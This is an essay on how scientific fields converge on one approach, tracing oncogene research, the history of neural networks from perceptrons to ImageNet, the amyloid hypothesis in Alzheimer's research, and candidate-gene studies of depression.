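Biologists had found ABL through a mouse leukaemia virus, so the field of the unpopular virus programme had contributed to imatinib, one of the great successes of cancer medicine. Imatinib also depended on older work by researchers who studied stained chromosomes under microscopes and had identified the swap by 1973, before the bandwagon began. Varmus pairs imatinib with trastuzumab, an antibody for breast cancers that make too much of a protein called HER2, whose gene is closely related to a known proto-oncogene. Key trials of both drugs appeared in 2001, about 25 years after the src experiments, so a funder judging oncogene research by its cures in 1990 would have seen very little.

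Chronic myeloid leukaemia is unusually simple, however, because almost every patient has the same genetic fault. Many solid tumours contain a mixture of cells with different mutations, and some of those cells may survive a drug that targets only one mutation. Ras genes were among the first major oncogenes discovered, yet in 2016 Varmus was still calling for more work on controlling the cancers they drive. American regulators approved the first drug that directly targets a mutant ras protein in 2021.

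In 1983, Weinberg welcomed a theory that was beginning to make sense of an incomprehensible disease. He later called that period one of "reductionist triumphalism" in *Coming Full Circle* (2014). He also told NPR, in a report carried by its member station KIOS (2015), that attempts to reduce cancer to a few simple processes "may not really work that easily".

Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, argue that funders who followed the crowd helped entrench a mistaken view of the disease. They point out that some tumours have few or no recurrent mutations, while healthy tissue often contains mutations that supposedly cause cancer. Moles contain many of these mutations but rarely become malignant. In a 1970s experiment, biologists injected cancer cells into mouse embryos, and the mice grew up free of cancer even though most of their organs contained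 descendants of those cells. Huang and colleagues favour two explanations that they say the genetic view sidelined. In one, a cell's genes regulate each other and settle into stable patterns of activity, and cancer begins when a cell falls into a pattern never found in healthy tissue. In the other, cancer is a failure of tissue organization.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that a single mutation is enough to cause cancer, but weaker evidence against genes having a central role. Huang and colleagues accept that mutations can make it easier for a cell to enter a cancerous pattern. They also say that drugs aimed at such mutations have "invariably" run into relapse, which is hard to reconcile with the survival figures for imatinib. Much of their evidence comes from DNA sequencing that researchers did because they believed in the genetic view, so the bandwagon did at least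 produce data that critics could use against that view.

It is less clear whether the focus on oncogenes also held back the alternatives. Rauch, Blott and Stewart (2017), in *Taking a broader view of things*, blame grants of three to five years and reviewers who favour what they already believe. Their argument about incentives fits what Fujimura's interviewees told her, but it includes no measurement of what rival approaches lost. Epigenetics, the study of how cells switch genes on and off without changing their sequence, is a mixed case. *Evidence of Epigenetic Oncogenesis* recounts that Andrew Feinberg and Bert Vogelstein were already studying it in cancer in the early 1980s, but as a companion to the oncogene theory. Feinberg proposed a competing epigenetic model only in about 2006. The dominance of oncogenes may have delayed it, but the two ideas were never wholly opposed, and in the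 2010s researchers found that mutations can themselves disrupt epigenetic controls.

Immunology is the clearest example of why it would have been a mistake to put every cancer researcher on oncogenes. Treatments that turn the immune system against tumours have been among the major recent successes in cancer medicine. Varmus writes that they owe much less to tumour virology than to fundamental immunology, though his own field was tumour virology. Sloan-Kettering had moved away from fundamental immunology in the 1980s, and patients benefited because immunologists elsewhere kept working on it.

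## Neural networks: abandoned by most researchers, then adopted by nearly all

Research on neural networks came closer to disappearing than research on cancer immunology did. Neural networks were a leading approach to AI in the early 1960s and are now the basis of nearly all the most capable AI systems, but by 1970 most of the American engineers working on them had left the field. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved. Their accounts show that much of the exodus came before *Perceptrons* (1969), the book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT that is usually blamed for it.

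### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize patterns. The first one had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed connections. An output unit multiplied each association unit's signal by an adjustable weight, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. A simple rule changed the weights after each wrong answer. If any setting of the weights could sort the training examples correctly, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

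For some tasks no such setting exists. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, and should fire only when exactly one input is on. Then w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and t can't be negative, because otherwise the unit would fire with both inputs off. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit fires when both inputs are on. An extra "hidden" unit solves the problem. Let both weights be 1 and t be 0.5, and let the hidden unit fire only when both inputs are on, sending −2 to the output unit. With both inputs on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below the threshold, so the output unit stays off.

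Minsky and Papert asked how many sensors an association unit would have to be connected to for the perceptron to do harder tasks, including two that an ordinary computer program could do easily. To tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every sensor. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs some units connected to more and more sensors as the grid grows, reaching many hundreds on a 100 × 100 grid. This was a serious limitation because the perceptron was supposed to work by combining small, local observations.

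These proofs applied to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing it an important research problem. Many readers still concluded that the book had discredited all neural networks. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in 1970 that perceptron researchers had always regarded the simple machine as only a first step. He added that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. Block was right about the limits of the proofs, but he had no good method for training the larger networks.

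### Why researchers left

The lack of such a method had already driven researchers away. In 1962, Rosenblatt himself had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train networks with several layers. Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that his group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training them. By about 1966 the group had turned to adaptive filters, which used the same learning rule as its neural networks. These filters later let modems send about four times as much data down a telephone line, so Widrow's talent was not wasted when he left neural networks. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up at about the same time and began building a mobile robot called Shakey using symbolic AI, the rival approach in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules.

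Olazaran argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically compelling, and that it prevailed because symbolic AI had more money and more powerful allies. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) similarly attributes the standard reading of their book to the rise of symbolic AI. This explains well why people stretched the proofs to cover networks that Minsky and Papert had not analysed. It explains less convincingly why researchers left the field, since Olazaran's own interviewees said they left largely because they were stuck. But they were speaking more than twenty years later, and Minsky had been making many of the same criticisms in public since about 1960, so his arguments could have discouraged people long before the book appeared.

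Money mattered too. Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky had acted partly because they believed neural networks were wasting "funding and research energy". Rosenblatt's main supporter was the Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff helped fund AI. Denicoff said that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. By one estimate, ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974, and it favoured symbolic AI. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt had already failed to win funding on that scale well before 1969. The Stanford Research Institute group did persuade ARPA to pay for Shakey, but this took up to two years, partly because some of the people it had to convince disliked its earlier work on perceptrons.

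*Perceptrons* probably did more to keep newcomers out than to drive away researchers already in the field. Minsky said in 1981 that the book had been "too good", because he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. A student looking for a doable problem would have found many more in symbolic AI, along with better access to computers. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971.

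### The researchers who stayed, and the return

Small groups in Europe, Japan and the United States kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Many of them studied the brain or human memory, so they could publish in neuroscience and psychology without persuading AI researchers that the networks were useful. Their work kept the approach under test after most researchers had dropped it, much as slow communication does in Zollman's model.

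Researchers overcame the training problem in the 1980s with a method called backpropagation. Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly from off to on, so a tiny change to an early weight usually had no effect on the output and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation uses units whose output varies smoothly. It starts from the error at the output, E, and works backward through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much E would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then changes w by −η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. Several people had found versions of the method earlier, but it became popular in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that hidden units trained this way could learn useful features.

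A bandwagon followed almost at once. Olazaran cites a count by two MIT researchers in which the field grew from about 200 people in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. A 1985 meeting in Santa Barbara drew 60 people, and a 1987 conference in San Diego drew 1,500. A manager at DARPA (formerly ARPA) said neural networks were more important than the atom bomb. The agency considered spending $390 million over eight years but settled on $33 million over 28 months. Many of the hopes went unmet, and neural networks became unfashionable again in the 1990s as much of machine learning moved to methods that were easier to train and analyse. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write in *Neurons spike back* that the symbolic camp had long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks.

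CIFAR, a Canadian institute that brings together researchers from different universities, was one of the funders that stayed with neural networks. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, Hinton was among the first researchers in its first programme, which began in 1983 and covered AI and robotics. In 2004 he founded a CIFAR programme on neural computation, which brought him together with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as Farrow (2019) recounts in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*. CIFAR funds its programmes for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. This gave the group time to work on an approach that might not produce quick results.

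The 2004 neural computation programme was also cheap. In a later period, CIFAR's entire core budget was about $21 million a year, according to a Government of Canada evaluation (2022), and neural computation was only one of several programmes. The 2004 programme is unlikely to have cost more than a small part of that amount.

The decisive result came in 2012, in an annual contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet. For each photograph, a program guessed five of 1,000 categories, and it made an error if none was correct. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Other computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two, and by 2015 the winning network's error rate was below 4%.

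### How hardware helped choose the winner

The 2012 network used backpropagation, which was already well known, and trained for about a week on two graphics processors (GPUs) designed for video games. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Drawing a game scene and training a neural network both involve applying the same operation to many numbers at once. A symbolic program that has to keep choosing between different rules gains much less from a GPU. The companies that developed GPUs for gamers had therefore unintentionally given neural networks a large advantage.

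The argument also affects how much the earlier neglect mattered. Training the 2012 network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969 could do roughly 10 million a second in practice, so the training would have taken it about 1,600 years. Special-purpose circuits might have been faster, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* points out that they would have needed a lot of silicon, which would probably have been unaffordable. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, told Discover in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up".

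Neglect probably slowed progress more in later years. The fastest supercomputer of the mid-1990s could have trained the same network in a month or two, but nobody had yet collected and labelled a million suitable photographs. More researchers could have collected the images sooner and developed better training methods on smaller problems. Even in the 1970s, a larger group of researchers might have made backpropagation widely known before 1986, since the method needs only calculus and a modest computer.

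Researchers can also influence which hardware exists. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. In practice, the biggest customers have the most influence. Once neural networks were succeeding, companies designed chips specifically for them, and Hooker warns that such specialization makes it increasingly costly to pursue less popular ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If chipmakers keep optimizing for transformers, a design such as text diffusion could lose out for lack of efficient hardware, even if it would be better in the long run.

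### Did AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure how far the field had converged. They took 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used software to group words that tend to occur together into about 560 usable topics. They then measured diversity in three ways:

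- Balance is higher when papers are spread more evenly across topics. One version is Shannon's H, with each topic's share of the total as its probability.
- The Rao-Stirling index also counts how different the topics are. It adds up pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics, where the p's are their shares and d is the distance between them. Two topics at distance 1 score 0.5 if they have equal shares and 0.18 if the split is 90/10.
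- The Weitzman measure counts the distances between topics but ignores their shares, so a neglected topic adds as much as a popular one if it is equally distinctive.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure mostly rose and levelled off earlier. Other ways of selecting papers and finding topics gave broadly similar results, though some showed a decline at the end. So the first years of the deep learning boom made the field more diverse by these measures, as researchers took the technique into new areas. The evidence for later narrowing is weaker than the paper's title might suggest, because diversity mostly just stopped rising.

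Papers with at least one author at a company were less diverse than the rest on all three measures, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations and computing infrastructure, while universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. The difference is less certain between individual institutions. Klinger and colleagues ran regressions on 188 organisations, allowing for how much each published. Companies were narrower in all twelve regressions that used balance or the Rao-Stirling index, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only three. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft. Company papers received about twice as many citations on average, so companies may have influenced the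 field's direction more than their share of papers suggests.

Topics are an imperfect guide to portfolio risk because a field can spread to new topics while converging on one method. Papers on hospital scans and speech recognition, for example, may count as very different topics even though both rely on deep neural networks. Klinger and colleagues did find that topics associated with symbolic AI had become less prominent. However, their data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show how chatbots changed AI research.

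### Judging past choices by the result

The minority who stayed with neural networks turned out to be right, and the field would probably have progressed faster with more of them. The later influx of researchers also helped. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and they depend on shared software, specialized chips and a supply of trained people that a small community could not have produced. But no rival approach has had comparable resources since 2012, so nobody knows how well one would have done with similar support.

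Even when an approach clearly wins, its success is only weak evidence that an earlier decision to back it was wise. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, a field that put everyone on approach A and succeeded would look wise, even though a 60/40 split would have had a better chance of success. Suppose an observer thinks concentrating was equally likely to be wise or unwise, and that it had a 70% chance of success if wise and a 40% chance if unwise. Seeing it succeed should raise the observer's confidence that it was wise from 50% to only about 64%.

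People also remember minorities who were proved right more easily than those who were wrong. If a field neglects ten approaches and each independently has a 5% chance of proving right, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Historians will then have a striking story of neglect, even if a funder at the time could not have told that approach from the other nine. Denicoff said he had often heard researchers insist that one more year, or one more million dollars, would have been enough. Rosenblatt's field eventually succeeded, but it needed far more time and money than that.

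It is fairer to judge these choices by what researchers knew at the time. In 1966 nobody could reliably train a network with several layers, so most researchers had good reason to work on something else. Leaving so little money for the few who wanted to continue is harder to defend, because their work was cheap and the book's judgement about larger networks was only a guess. Researchers who joined after 2012 had much better evidence. The ImageNet result was a large improvement on a test that all the entrants had taken, and other laboratories could check it with two graphics cards. But it was evidence about recognizing images, so researchers who gave up other approaches to language or reasoning because of it were still gambling.

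## Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's researchers in the early 1990s had a good deal of evidence for their approach, unlike neural network researchers in the 1960s. Genetic discoveries had persuaded most Alzheimer's researchers that a protein fragment called amyloid-beta starts the disease, which is the most common cause of dementia. Yet no drug based on that idea convincingly slowed the disease until 2022, and experts still disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit. Scientists with other ideas say colleagues committed to amyloid kept them from getting funding, publishing in journals and finding jobs.

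### Why amyloid looked like the cause

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had died with dementia and found sticky plaques between the neurons and tangles of fibres inside them. The plaques consist mostly of amyloid-beta, which enzymes cut from a larger protein called APP, and the tangles consist of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, in which amyloid-beta builds up first and leads to tangles, the death of neurons and finally dementia. If they were right, a drug that removed amyloid-beta, or stopped the brain from making it, should slow or prevent the disease.

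The best evidence came from rare families whose members develop Alzheimer's before 65. Geneticists traced the disease to mutations in three genes, one for APP itself and two for proteins that help cut it. The mutations affect amyloid production from birth, so in these families the change in amyloid can't be a result of the disease. People with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of the APP gene, usually develop plaques by middle age. In 2012 geneticists in Iceland reported a rare APP variant that lowers amyloid production and protects against Alzheimer's. This genetic evidence was much better than the weak associations between genes and behaviour that psychiatric geneticists were publishing at the time. Mice with a mutated human APP gene also developed plaques and lost their memories, and they partly recovered when researchers removed the amyloid.

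But the family mutations account for fewer than 5% of cases, and other findings fitted the hypothesis less well. In 1991 a pathologist reported plaques in the brains of old people who had died without dementia. The amount of amyloid in patients' brains also correlated poorly with how impaired they were. Sceptics suspected that plaques were a result of the damage to the brain rather than its cause. Hardy and Higgins themselves allowed that injury to neurons could trigger amyloid deposits, as Guth (2026) points out in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*. Even if amyloid starts the disease, it may no longer be driving it by the time a patient has symptoms.

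### Grants, journals and jobs

*The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer’s ‘cabal’ thwarted progress* (2019), by the journalist Sharon Begley for the health news site STAT, draws on interviews with scientists who had worked on other ideas about the disease. Rachael Neve, who had helped to clone the APP gene in 1987, wanted to study how neurons die. An official at an NIH institute told her she would get no more of its grants unless she at least collaborated with amyloid researchers. A friend on an NIH review panel told George Perry that his proposal had failed because he opposed the amyloid hypothesis. A junior researcher in Nikolaos Robakis's laboratory left for a safer subject after seeing Robakis's proposals get very low scores.

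In 1991, Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found herpes virus in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper. In 2004 she applied unsuccessfully for an Alzheimer's Association fellowship intended for unconventional work. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but another scored her 3 out of 10 on key criteria and a third called the role of microbes "a fringe topic".

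Drug companies had their own reasons to stay with amyloid. Raymond Tesi, who wanted to develop an anti-inflammatory treatment, said that companies and investors would barely meet anyone who wasn't working on amyloid. An industry scientist told Begley that executives whose amyloid drugs failed could say they had followed the best academic advice, while executives who had backed something unusual could not.

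Two leading amyloid researchers rejected the charge that they had blocked rivals. Paul Aisen said funders had a duty to choose the most promising studies and had done so. Dennis Selkoe blamed low NIH budgets for the neglect of other ideas, but added that with broader research "we would be more advanced now". In a 2025 rebuttal, which Guth summarizes, Selkoe argued that researchers had converged on amyloid because the genetic and clinical evidence was strong.

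Some of Begley's sources are hard to dismiss, even though she sought out people with complaints and rejected applicants in every field tend to think that reviewers treated them unfairly. Zaven Khachaturian, who had overseen the NIH's early Alzheimer's funding, told her that amyloid had become "an almost religious belief system". Robakis had received NIH money continuously. Selkoe's concession also carries weight because it went against his own side.

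Reviewers could have shut out unusual ideas without intending to. Suppose a proposal needs good scores from all four of its reviewers. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of strongly disliking a conventional proposal, it passes 81% of the time. If that chance rises to 30% for an unconventional proposal, it passes only 24% of the time, even if most reviewers would have been happy to fund it.

Limited funding is also a partial defence of the field's concentration on amyloid. In Kitcher's model, a small field should put a larger share of its researchers on the best approach than a large field should. But NIH spending on Alzheimer's research rose from $425 million in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2019, so this defence was much weaker by the end of the decade.

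### How much of the field worked on amyloid

Tesi estimated that in 2015, 90% of spending on Alzheimer's research and drug development rested on the idea that reducing amyloid would treat the disease. Recent counts of drugs in trials show a lower share for amyloid. Jeffrey Cummings, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), leads an annual count of drugs in registered trials. *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline* (Cummings, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted 138 drugs, 25 of which (18%) targeted amyloid. The 2026 count found 158 drugs. UNLV (2026) puts amyloid's share of these at 18%, and PharmaVoice (2026), a trade publication, puts it at 16%.

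| Measure | Amyloid's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in trials, 2016 | 33% | UNLV |
| Drugs in trials, January 2025 | 18% | Cummings and colleagues |
| Drugs in Phase 3 trials, January 2025 | 23% | Cummings and colleagues |
| Drugs in trials, January 2026 | 16–18% | PharmaVoice, UNLV |
| Phase 2 and 3 trials ending 2010–2026 | 31% | Guth |
| The 12 largest terminated trials, 2010–2026 | 92% | Guth |
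| NIH Alzheimer's spending, 2022 (projects mentioning amyloid) | about 50% | POZ |

The NIH figure is probably too high, because a project on inflammation may mention amyloid without depending on the hypothesis. Counts of drugs probably understate amyloid's share, because a trial of 1,500 patients costs far more than a trial of 100, and companies ran many of their biggest trials on amyloid. Guth's list of the largest trials somewhat exaggerates amyloid's share of the biggest trials, since it leaves out those that ran to completion. Well over a third of the money for trials in the 2010s probably went to amyloid, but the evidence does not support a figure of 90%.

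Individual rival hypotheses have been tested in far fewer trials than amyloid. Guth counted 153 trials on amyloid, 23 on tau and 22 on inflammation. *History and progress of hypotheses and clinical trials for Alzheimer’s disease* found that only 0.5% of trials up to 2019 tested the idea that viruses are involved.

### Two decades of failed trials

Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, found 413 Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2012. These tested 244 compounds, and regulators approved only one, memantine, which treats symptoms. The widely quoted failure rate of 99.6% comes from these figures and covers Alzheimer's drugs of every kind.

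Bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab were among the first amyloid antibodies to reach large trials. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not slow the disease, but also that they removed little plaque. The drugs' failure was therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a drug cleared the plaques.

Other companies tried to block BACE, an enzyme that makes the first of the two cuts that release amyloid-beta. Three such drugs (verubecestat, lanabecestat and elenbecestat) failed in five large trials, and patients on elenbecestat had more side effects than those on a placebo. BACE has other functions in healthy neurons, as a 2014 paper had warned. The three programmes shared this weakness, so a sponsor that had backed all three would have been much less diversified than it seemed.

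Guth blames institutions for trials like these. He points out that all 12 of the largest terminated trials began after a rival theory had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. This is weak evidence, since nearly every medical hypothesis has published rivals. He also says that companies launched later BACE trials after earlier drugs had failed. The companies had reason to worry about BACE in 2016, when the last two of the five trials began, but no Phase 3 BACE trial had failed yet. Merck stopped its first large verubecestat trial in February 2017.

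In March 2019, Biogen stopped two identically designed trials of aducanumab, an antibody that did clear plaques, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial appeared to show a benefit and the other did not. *Aducanumab* (Karlawish, 2019) described a year in which researchers and patients went from "crushing despair to giddy optimism". American regulators approved the drug in 2021 on the grounds that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help, but few doctors used it and Biogen later withdrew it.

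### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two trials, one of lecanemab and one of donanemab, gave the first reasonably clear evidence that removing amyloid slows the disease. Each randomly assigned people with early Alzheimer's to the antibody or a placebo for about 18 months. Researchers then rated each person's memory, orientation, judgement, social life, home life and self-care, and added the ratings into a score from 0 to 18, where higher is worse.

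| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
| Relative slowing | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug / placebo | 12.6% / 1.7% | 24.0% / 2.1% |

If patients decline at a steady rate, those on either drug had declined about as much after 18 months as the placebo group had after 13. Most of the brain swelling caused no symptoms, but three people in the donanemab trial died after serious swelling or bleeding. Patients also need regular scans and infusions.

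An average difference of 0.45 points is less than the smallest possible change in one person's score, which is half a point, but it can conceal larger effects in some patients. If 45% of patients were one point better off and the rest gained nothing, the average would be the same. Guth cites another argument against the drugs, a 2025 analysis by Lanctôt and colleagues. It found that even stopping the disease completely would not produce a big enough difference to meet published thresholds for a meaningful benefit in mild dementia. But patients would surely value a drug that stopped their decline, so the problem is with using those thresholds in short trials.

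The most sceptical recent assessment is a review for Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical evidence. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 trials of seven antibodies in 20,342 people. After 18 months, the drugs improved scores on a cognitive test by 0.11 standard deviations, which the reviewers called trivial. Brain swelling affected 119 in every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 in every 1,000 on a placebo, according to Cochrane's plain-language summary. The reviewers found no increase in deaths or in serious side effects overall. They advised researchers to focus on other mechanisms.

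Critics replied that 15 of the 17 trials had tested failed or withdrawn drugs (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Bernath and colleagues argue that these trials diluted the results of the two drugs that worked. They are right that a patient considering lecanemab should look at the lecanemab trial. The pooled average is also a poor test of whether removing plaques helps, since several of the drugs barely removed them. But looking only at the two successes introduces a different bias, because the best results among many trials of similar drugs are usually partly due to luck.

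Side effects may also have influenced the ratings. Patients with brain swelling could guess that they were on the real drug, and some may have felt or reported that they were doing better as a result. In an extension of the lecanemab trial, patients reportedly declined more slowly over three to four years, but they all took the drug, so there was no placebo group for comparison.

Both sides agree that the effect is modest, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. The drugs removed most of the amyloid from many patients' brains, but patients kept getting worse. Supporters say that treatment came too late, because amyloid can start building up 25 years before symptoms. Early results from a small group of people with the family mutations suggest that another antibody, gantenerumab, may delay symptoms when taken for an average of eight years. Two larger trials,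 of lecanemab and donanemab in people with plaques but no symptoms, were still under way in August 2026. If clearing plaques that early makes no difference either, it will be very hard to defend amyloid as a target for most patients.

### The fabricated images

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that they had found a particular form of amyloid-beta that impaired memory in rats. In 2022 Piller's *Blots on a field?* reported that the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag had found signs of image tampering in this paper and many others. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, and every author except Lesné agreed.

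The amyloid hypothesis as a whole did not rest on fraud, although some commentators concluded that it did. The family mutations were known by the mid-1990s, and companies had tested an amyloid vaccine in patients by 2002. Lecanemab and donanemab target other forms of amyloid-beta. Ashe told Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, that she had warned for over 20 years that drugs aimed at plaques were unlikely to work.

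The paper mostly influenced research into oligomers, which are small, soluble clumps of amyloid-beta. According to POZ, annual NIH funding for Alzheimer's projects labelled with both "amyloid" and "oligomer" rose from almost nothing to $287 million in the 16 years after the paper appeared. That is about 9% of the NIH's Alzheimer's spending in 2022, but the share that depended on the paper must have been much smaller, because many groups studied other oligomers. The Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof believed the affair had wasted money and thought, but other experts told Being Patient, in *Hyperbole, Misinfo*, that the paper had no noteworthy effect on the field's direction.

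The affair does reveal a weakness in how the field checked its results. Lesné was almost the only researcher to detect the protein, as Works in Progress notes in *A review of Charles Piller's Doctored*. Other laboratories evidently had little to gain from publishing a failure to find it. But that problem could also arise in a field with more varied research, and the case that Alzheimer's research was too concentrated would be just as strong if Lesné's images had been genuine.

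### What a wider portfolio could have done

By 2016 two-thirds of the drugs in trials already had targets other than amyloid. Spreading research across more targets would therefore mainly have changed the largest trials and the basic research of the 1990s and 2000s, which determined what companies could test. The Phase 2 trials in the 2025 count needed about 160 people each, so one trial of 1,300 people used as many volunteers as eight of these. Sponsors could have run one large BACE trial, waited for the result, and spent the rest on early tests of other ideas, but competing companies had no reason to wait for each other. A trial of 160 people would also usually miss a benefit as small as lecanemab's, so some promising drugs would have looked like failures.

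Nearly all the trials shared a risk that more variety in targets would not have removed. In January 2025, only 8 of the 182 active trials included people at risk of Alzheimer's who still had normal cognition. If treatment has to begin before symptoms do, drugs for amyloid, tau and inflammation could all fail in the other trials because they were given too late.

Several alternatives have now had serious tests, with poor results. Semaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved some biological markers in trials of 3,808 people but did not slow cognitive decline. A drug meant to activate the brain's immune cells reached its target but did not help patients. Tesi's anti-inflammatory drug missed its main goal in a Phase 2 trial in 2025. The same year, researchers at Columbia University reported that an antiviral had failed to slow decline in people with early Alzheimer's and evidence of herpes infection.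 Tau looks more encouraging, as Biogen reported positive Phase 2 data in 2026. Still, the failures make it hard to believe the claim by Daniel Alkon, a former NIH neuroscientist, that the field would be 10 or 15 years ahead without amyloid's dominance.

They don't prove that the alternatives were always unpromising. An approach with little funding for 20 years may reach its first big trial with a badly chosen drug, or without a good way to pick suitable patients. The growth of the NIH's budget offers a partial test. The NIH will spend more than $3.9 billion on Alzheimer's and related dementias in fiscal 2026, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, an advocacy group. Hodes (2024) told NIH advisers in *Alzheimer’s and Related Dementias Research Update* that the NIH's ageing institute had helped bring 22 drug candidates into early trials by late 2024. These candidates had a wide range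 of targets. If lack of money was the main obstacle, some of them should do better than the alternatives tested so far. But a new target can take well over a decade to produce a drug, so the results may not be clear until the 2030s.

Grant records could show sooner whether reviewers held unconventional proposals to a higher standard. If they did, the unconventional projects that only just won funding should have turned out better, on average, than the amyloid projects that only just won it. If reviewers applied the same standard to both, the two groups should have done about equally well. Comparing citations would be misleading, because many more researchers are available to cite a paper on amyloid. Better measures would be how often other laboratories reproduced the findings and how often the findings led to a drug that worked in patients.

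## Candidate genes in psychiatry: a literature built on weak tests

Psychiatrists who studied depression had no families in which a single mutation causes the disease, as Alzheimer's researchers did. They knew from twin studies that genes influence depression, but not which genes, so from the 1990s many of them guessed, using the candidate-gene method. A researcher chooses a gene that might plausibly affect a disorder, tests one variant of it in a few hundred people, and reports an association if the variant is more common in those with the disorder. The Atlantic's *A Waste of 1,000 Research Papers* (2019) counts more than 1,000 papers on links between depression and just 18 such genes. Most of the associations those papers reported were probably false.

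### The serotonin transporter gene

The most popular candidate was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that carries serotonin back into brain cells. Common antidepressants act on this protein, so the gene was a sensible guess. Part of the gene comes in a short and a long version, and the short version makes the gene less active. In 1996 a European team reported that the short version was more common in 454 people with mood disorders than in 570 people without them. Other teams then got inconsistent results.

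Caspi and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, proposed that the short version of the serotonin transporter gene makes people more vulnerable to stress. They studied 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since childhood, recorded stressful events between ages 21 and 26, and assessed depression at 26. The gene had no direct association with depression. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short copy had recently been depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies.

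Caspi and colleagues also checked whether the same pattern appeared for depression at 18 and 21, before the events had happened. It did not, which made it less likely that the events merely reflected some other inherited risk. They warned against discussing clinical uses until someone had replicated the findings.

The evidence was still thin. Only 29 people had two long copies and four or more stressful events, so the 17% is about five people. Four more cases among those 29 would have nearly closed the gap. The formal tests used the whole group, but their p-values ranged from just under 0.01 to 0.056. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Several of these tests agreed, but they all used the same people.

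### Why so many researchers joined

By 2018 more than 8,000 papers had cited the 2003 study. Dick, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research*, attribute the rush to a few prominent papers, cheaper genetic testing and funding programmes that encouraged such work. A psychologist who already had a study of stressful events could add a genetic test, and a geneticist could add a questionnaire about stress, so either could get a publishable result without starting a new study.

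The idea also seemed to offer a way to settle the long debate over nature and nurture. Twin researchers had reported in 1995 that people with a depressed identical twin were especially likely to become depressed after severe stress. Few people outside their field took much notice until Caspi and colleagues named a specific gene.

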